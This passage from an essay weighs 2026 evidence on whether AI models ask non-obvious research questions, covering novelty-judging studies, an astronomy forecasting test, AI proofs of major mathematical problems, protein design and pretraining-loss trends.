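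The experts in this example could also be the weak point, because their time is expensive and developers often have another AI do the grading instead. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) show how badly that can go wrong in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They used AI to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers, then gave models the earlier work behind each question and asked for five new ones. For 50 of these cases, two experts and two AI judges compared GPT-5.5's best question with the one the human researchers had pursued and judged which was less obvious. The experts did not know which question was which.

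One expert preferred the human authors' question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. The AI judges preferred GPT-5.5's in 82% and 52%. The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers, much like the gap-filling Wolf describes. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since their questions had all led to published, highly cited papers, and the ones they abandoned are not visible. Still, this is a direct attempt to measure non-obvious questions, and the human authors came out ahead with the experts.

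A political science study found a similar result in November 2026. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics, and graders compared the proposals blind with condensed papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. Almost all of the frontier models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on study design, where GPT-4 had won only 9% of the time. But graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's. Hall and Myers are cautious about this result because their human graders didn't agree consistently on which questions were good, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to win.

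Researchers can avoid relying on graders by comparing a model's ideas with what scientists did next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature with a 2025 cutoff, then compared them with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Wolf wants questions that nobody else has thought of, but this method measures how well a model anticipates its field, so it would count a brilliant question as a miss if every scientist overlooked it in 2026.

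The astronomy study by Mao comes closest to what Wolf asked for. Mao froze sets of questions about the atmospheres of distant planets, using only papers published through 2020, and scored them against papers from 2021 to 2026. For each question, a program found the eight most similar later papers, and GPT-4.1 judged whether they answered it, made progress on it or ignored it. A separate label recorded whether they refuted the assumption behind it.

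Later papers addressed 96% of the 125 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote on its own, but they also addressed 73% of the questions generated from random templates. They fully answered 15% of the model's questions and 11% of the random ones, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the model's questions led to the refutation of an accepted result. Mao describes the pattern in a smaller trial as broad questions that later papers all address but don't settle.

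A system that started from the structure of the earlier evidence, such as conflicts between papers, did better. Later work answered 39% of its questions and overturned the assumption behind 13%. In the smaller trial, one such question was whether the surprisingly low amount of water reported on the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artifact of the data analysis. By 2025 three independent analyses had found that it was an artifact. So the study also measures something like the ability to challenge accepted knowledge, and much of the system's success comes from its method for finding weak spots in the literature rather than from the language model.

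GPT-4.1's training data ran well past 2020, so it may have included the later papers, and the model's questions resembled those papers in wording more than any other system's did. Mao therefore repeated the test with four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024. After the last cutoff, the only papers left were published after the model was trained. The share of GPT-4.1's questions that later work answered stayed about the same. Any memorized material seems to have made its questions sound relevant but not improved them.

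The scoring is less reliable. When two people labelled the same 90 items, their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Advanced AI models agreed with one another much more, at 0.60, so checking one AI judge against another would have made the labels look far more reliable than they are. The comparisons between systems held up under three different judges, but the percentages depend heavily on the judge.

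In August 2026 Mao froze another 200 questions from four generators, to be scored against papers published between 2027 and 2030. None of the models that wrote them can have read those papers.

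## What the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 show about Wolf's forecast

In his 2025 essay, Wolf made three claims that later events can test. He said that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. He forecast that they would soon produce a mathematical proof more elegant than the best human ones. And he said they would bring no scientific revolutions until developers found a way to reward them for questioning what they had learned.

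He also said that to make an Einstein-level breakthrough in mathematics, a model would have to find links between unrelated fields and use them to "propose a new area of fruitful mathematical research". Wolf described this as the usual basis for a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Solving a famous problem would not be enough. He set this standard in March 2025, before language models had solved any famous problems, so it was not a response to those results. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), they first solved one on 20 May 2026. That day, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

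### Four results from late 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that a tiny part of the fluid becomes infinitely fast. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that solutions can blow up. The company had taken up the problem after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved one of the institute's prize problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and the computing cost several million dollars.

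The unusual idea came from people, however. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a blowup, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa built one by pure analysis, combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described how slow waves in the fluid amplify small, fast ones until the fast ones take over, and then the process repeats. Their method needed an outside force pushing the fluid, and combining the layers made that force too rough to satisfy the prize rules. The AI's main contribution seems to have been a way to keep the force smooth. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed in a Navier–Stokes blowup, so people had already abandoned the consensus before the agents started.

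The October result looks more like a case of AI contradicting an accepted view. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could solve two basic problems substantially faster than the known ones. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. Under the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

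The faster algorithms have no practical use. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm halves the work only once the list has about 10^376 numbers. But researchers had shown many other problems to be hard by assuming that no such improvement was possible, and those arguments no longer hold.

In November came the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected average distribution. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Several independent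 checking programs accepted it within a day. The Clay Institute also has a $1 million prize for this problem, and in early December it still hadn't decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis hardly challenged accepted views, because mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of results that assumed it. The 167 years between Riemann's question and the proof also count against Wolf's remark that answers are often obvious once someone has asked the question.

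According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Anthropic published a five-page paper on 2 December, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every such operator maps some line into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether operators on Hilbert spaces, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, always have a comparable subspace. Claude constructed an operator that has none. Mathematicians already knew of such operators on more general spaces, so they had reason to take a negative answer seriously.

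People had posed all four problems long before a model worked on them. Wolf's standard is whether the solutions opened up new mathematics.

### Looking for a new field

The Riemann proof seemed the most likely to do so. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two unconnected areas. That is close to Wolf's standard. In early December, nobody could say whether the proof contained such an advance or Tao's expectation was wrong.

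According to the first assessments, the proof uses a very broad range of existing theory. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a project linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres.

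In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth. He used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two fields. Both figures were higher than for any of the other proofs, which included Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and his program sorted the steps by the names of files and results. It also counted links between fields that people had connected decades ago, so the map can't show whether Claude found a new link. He adds that mathematicians haven't spotted any new type of mathematics in the proof so far.

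It may take years to find out whether the proof contains a new field of mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could work out the result again from the idea. Nobody can do that with the proof's 17 million lines of code. Until someone finds a new field in it, the proof doesn't meet Wolf's standard.

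Noam Brown, an OpenAI employee, had drawn the same distinction. After one of the company's earlier announcements, he said that its Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", The Algorithmic Bridge reported.

Wolf's claim about unrelated facts has held up less well. It may have been true of the models of March 2025, but the limit didn't last. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that people had failed to solve for 60 years. They had started from Erdős's own framing, which was based on probability theory. A language model produced new knowledge by taking a different approach, one that specialists had missed, and its correct proof took less than a page.

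Wolf could reply that this is still manifold filling, or closing gaps in what people already know. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so in a sense every proof fills a gap. But if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as gap-filling, models can do far more by filling gaps than his essay suggested. If it doesn't count, models have done something he thought they couldn't. Wolf would need to define where existing knowledge ends before anyone could test his idea properly.

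### The elegant proof

The one success Wolf forecast has largely happened. After the 60-year-old problem was solved, the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman mentioned Erdős's idea of "Proofs from The Book", arguments so compact and elegant that God would have written them down.

In October OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule out these hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers. Ben Green of Oxford then found a simpler version by talking to Astra. Tao called it "particularly elegant", and Green said that "no human originality is claimed", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI models to shorten a version to three pages.

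Wolf wanted more than this, a proof that people would consider *much* more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. Nobody had solved either problem before, so there is no human proof for comparison. Still, respected mathematicians are praising AI proofs for their beauty less than two years after he predicted that they soon would.

The first version of an AI proof is often ugly. Buckmaster said the first proof Alpöge sent him during their work on fluids was "the most horrendous I have ever read". In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao distinguishes between a result's first proof and its right proof, and he thinks mathematicians should give more credit for finding the right one. Models can help find it too, as Green's case shows, but a person decided that the Landau–Siegel proof was worth improving.

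### Who did the doubting?

In October, before the Riemann proof, the astrophysicist Adam Frank argued for a modest reading of the mathematical results. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of work on them. He accepts that the results are a real achievement, but he thinks mathematics was always going to suit machines that are good at applying formal rules, while other sciences depend on experiments whose results nobody can work out in advance.

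His point about the problems supports Wolf. His explanation of the success is less convincing, because computers had applied formal rules for decades without coming close to solving these problems. The hard part was choosing which of countless permitted steps to take, and the new models are much better at that.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, raised a different objection in April. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes one of his best theorems, which took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Others used those definitions, and a 700-page book adopted his language. He later used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem in his field, which did far more for his reputation. He calls the David who solved that problem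 a "social parasite" of the better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

This illustrates Wolf's argument better than most of the examples Wolf chose. It also explains why some mathematicians didn't welcome the AI proofs. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use in physics, so most of its value lies in the ideas people develop while looking for it. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof.

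However, none of this explains the refutations. Wolf predicted that models would be yes-men, but a yes-man would not have overturned the 3SUM hypothesis, which a whole branch of computer science had taken for granted. The same is true of the conjecture refuted in May, in which Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the question as mathematically deep. Wolf wanted models to propose ideas that go against their training data, and in both cases they did so correctly.

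But these models may not have had to decide to doubt anything. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions always behave well and others to disprove it. A developer can do this with any yes-or-no question by assigning half the agents to the unpopular side. It doesn't matter if most of those agents are wrong, because a proof checker will reject their mistakes. Wolf was also more interested in assumptions that nobody thinks to question than in hypotheses, which people already know are unproven and open to refutation.

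Developers could try to narrow that gap by asking a model to list a field's unstated assumptions and then having agents challenge each one. In mathematics, the main obstacle would be the cost of running the agents. In other sciences, the agents would produce many plausible objections, and no program could sort the valid ones from the rest.

Wolf doesn't seem to have commented publicly on any of these results, but his essay gives some idea of what he might say. Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37 moment" and means it as high praise, but Wolf had already dismissed AlphaGo's Move 37 as a straight-A student's answer.

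### Results without a proof checker

Biology is a fairer test of Amodei's forecast, and checking results there takes laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this work, and here they still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five target molecules. UA.News (2026) reported, in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, that about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

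A success rate of 11% is practical because laboratories can test many proteins at once. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.89^20, or about 90%. Designs for the same target probably tend to fail together, so the real chance may be lower. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, and designing a protein for a given target is an established task. The work therefore supports Amodei's hope for better tools more than it counts against Wolf's doubts about AI asking new questions.

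Models did worse when success depended on judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. Even with the questions supplied, and although the agents did all the engineering competently themselves, the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models may do better.

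### Faster progress in prediction

Evidence from 2026 counts against claims that scaling has stalled. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss of 0.69, or a perplexity of 2, means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The AI evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

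Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed percentage of the loss that training can still remove. If that percentage is 11, a removable loss of 1 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.70, so each step gains less than the one before. To speed up, a developer has to increase its computing power much faster than before or find better methods and data. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

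This is strong evidence against a general slowdown, although it comes from one company and one kind of text. But Wolf expected models to keep getting better at the wrong thing, and he never predicted a slowdown. Pretraining loss can't show whether he was right, because it measures how well a model predicts what people wrote. A model that perfectly predicted the physics papers of 1904 would have a very low loss and would still reproduce their mistakes.

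Lower loss might still indirectly help models generate better questions. A model that understands a field better may produce good ideas more often, which gives reinforcement learning more of them to reward. Testing this would require comparing questions generated by models with different losses, which would raise the same scoring problems as every other test of question-asking.
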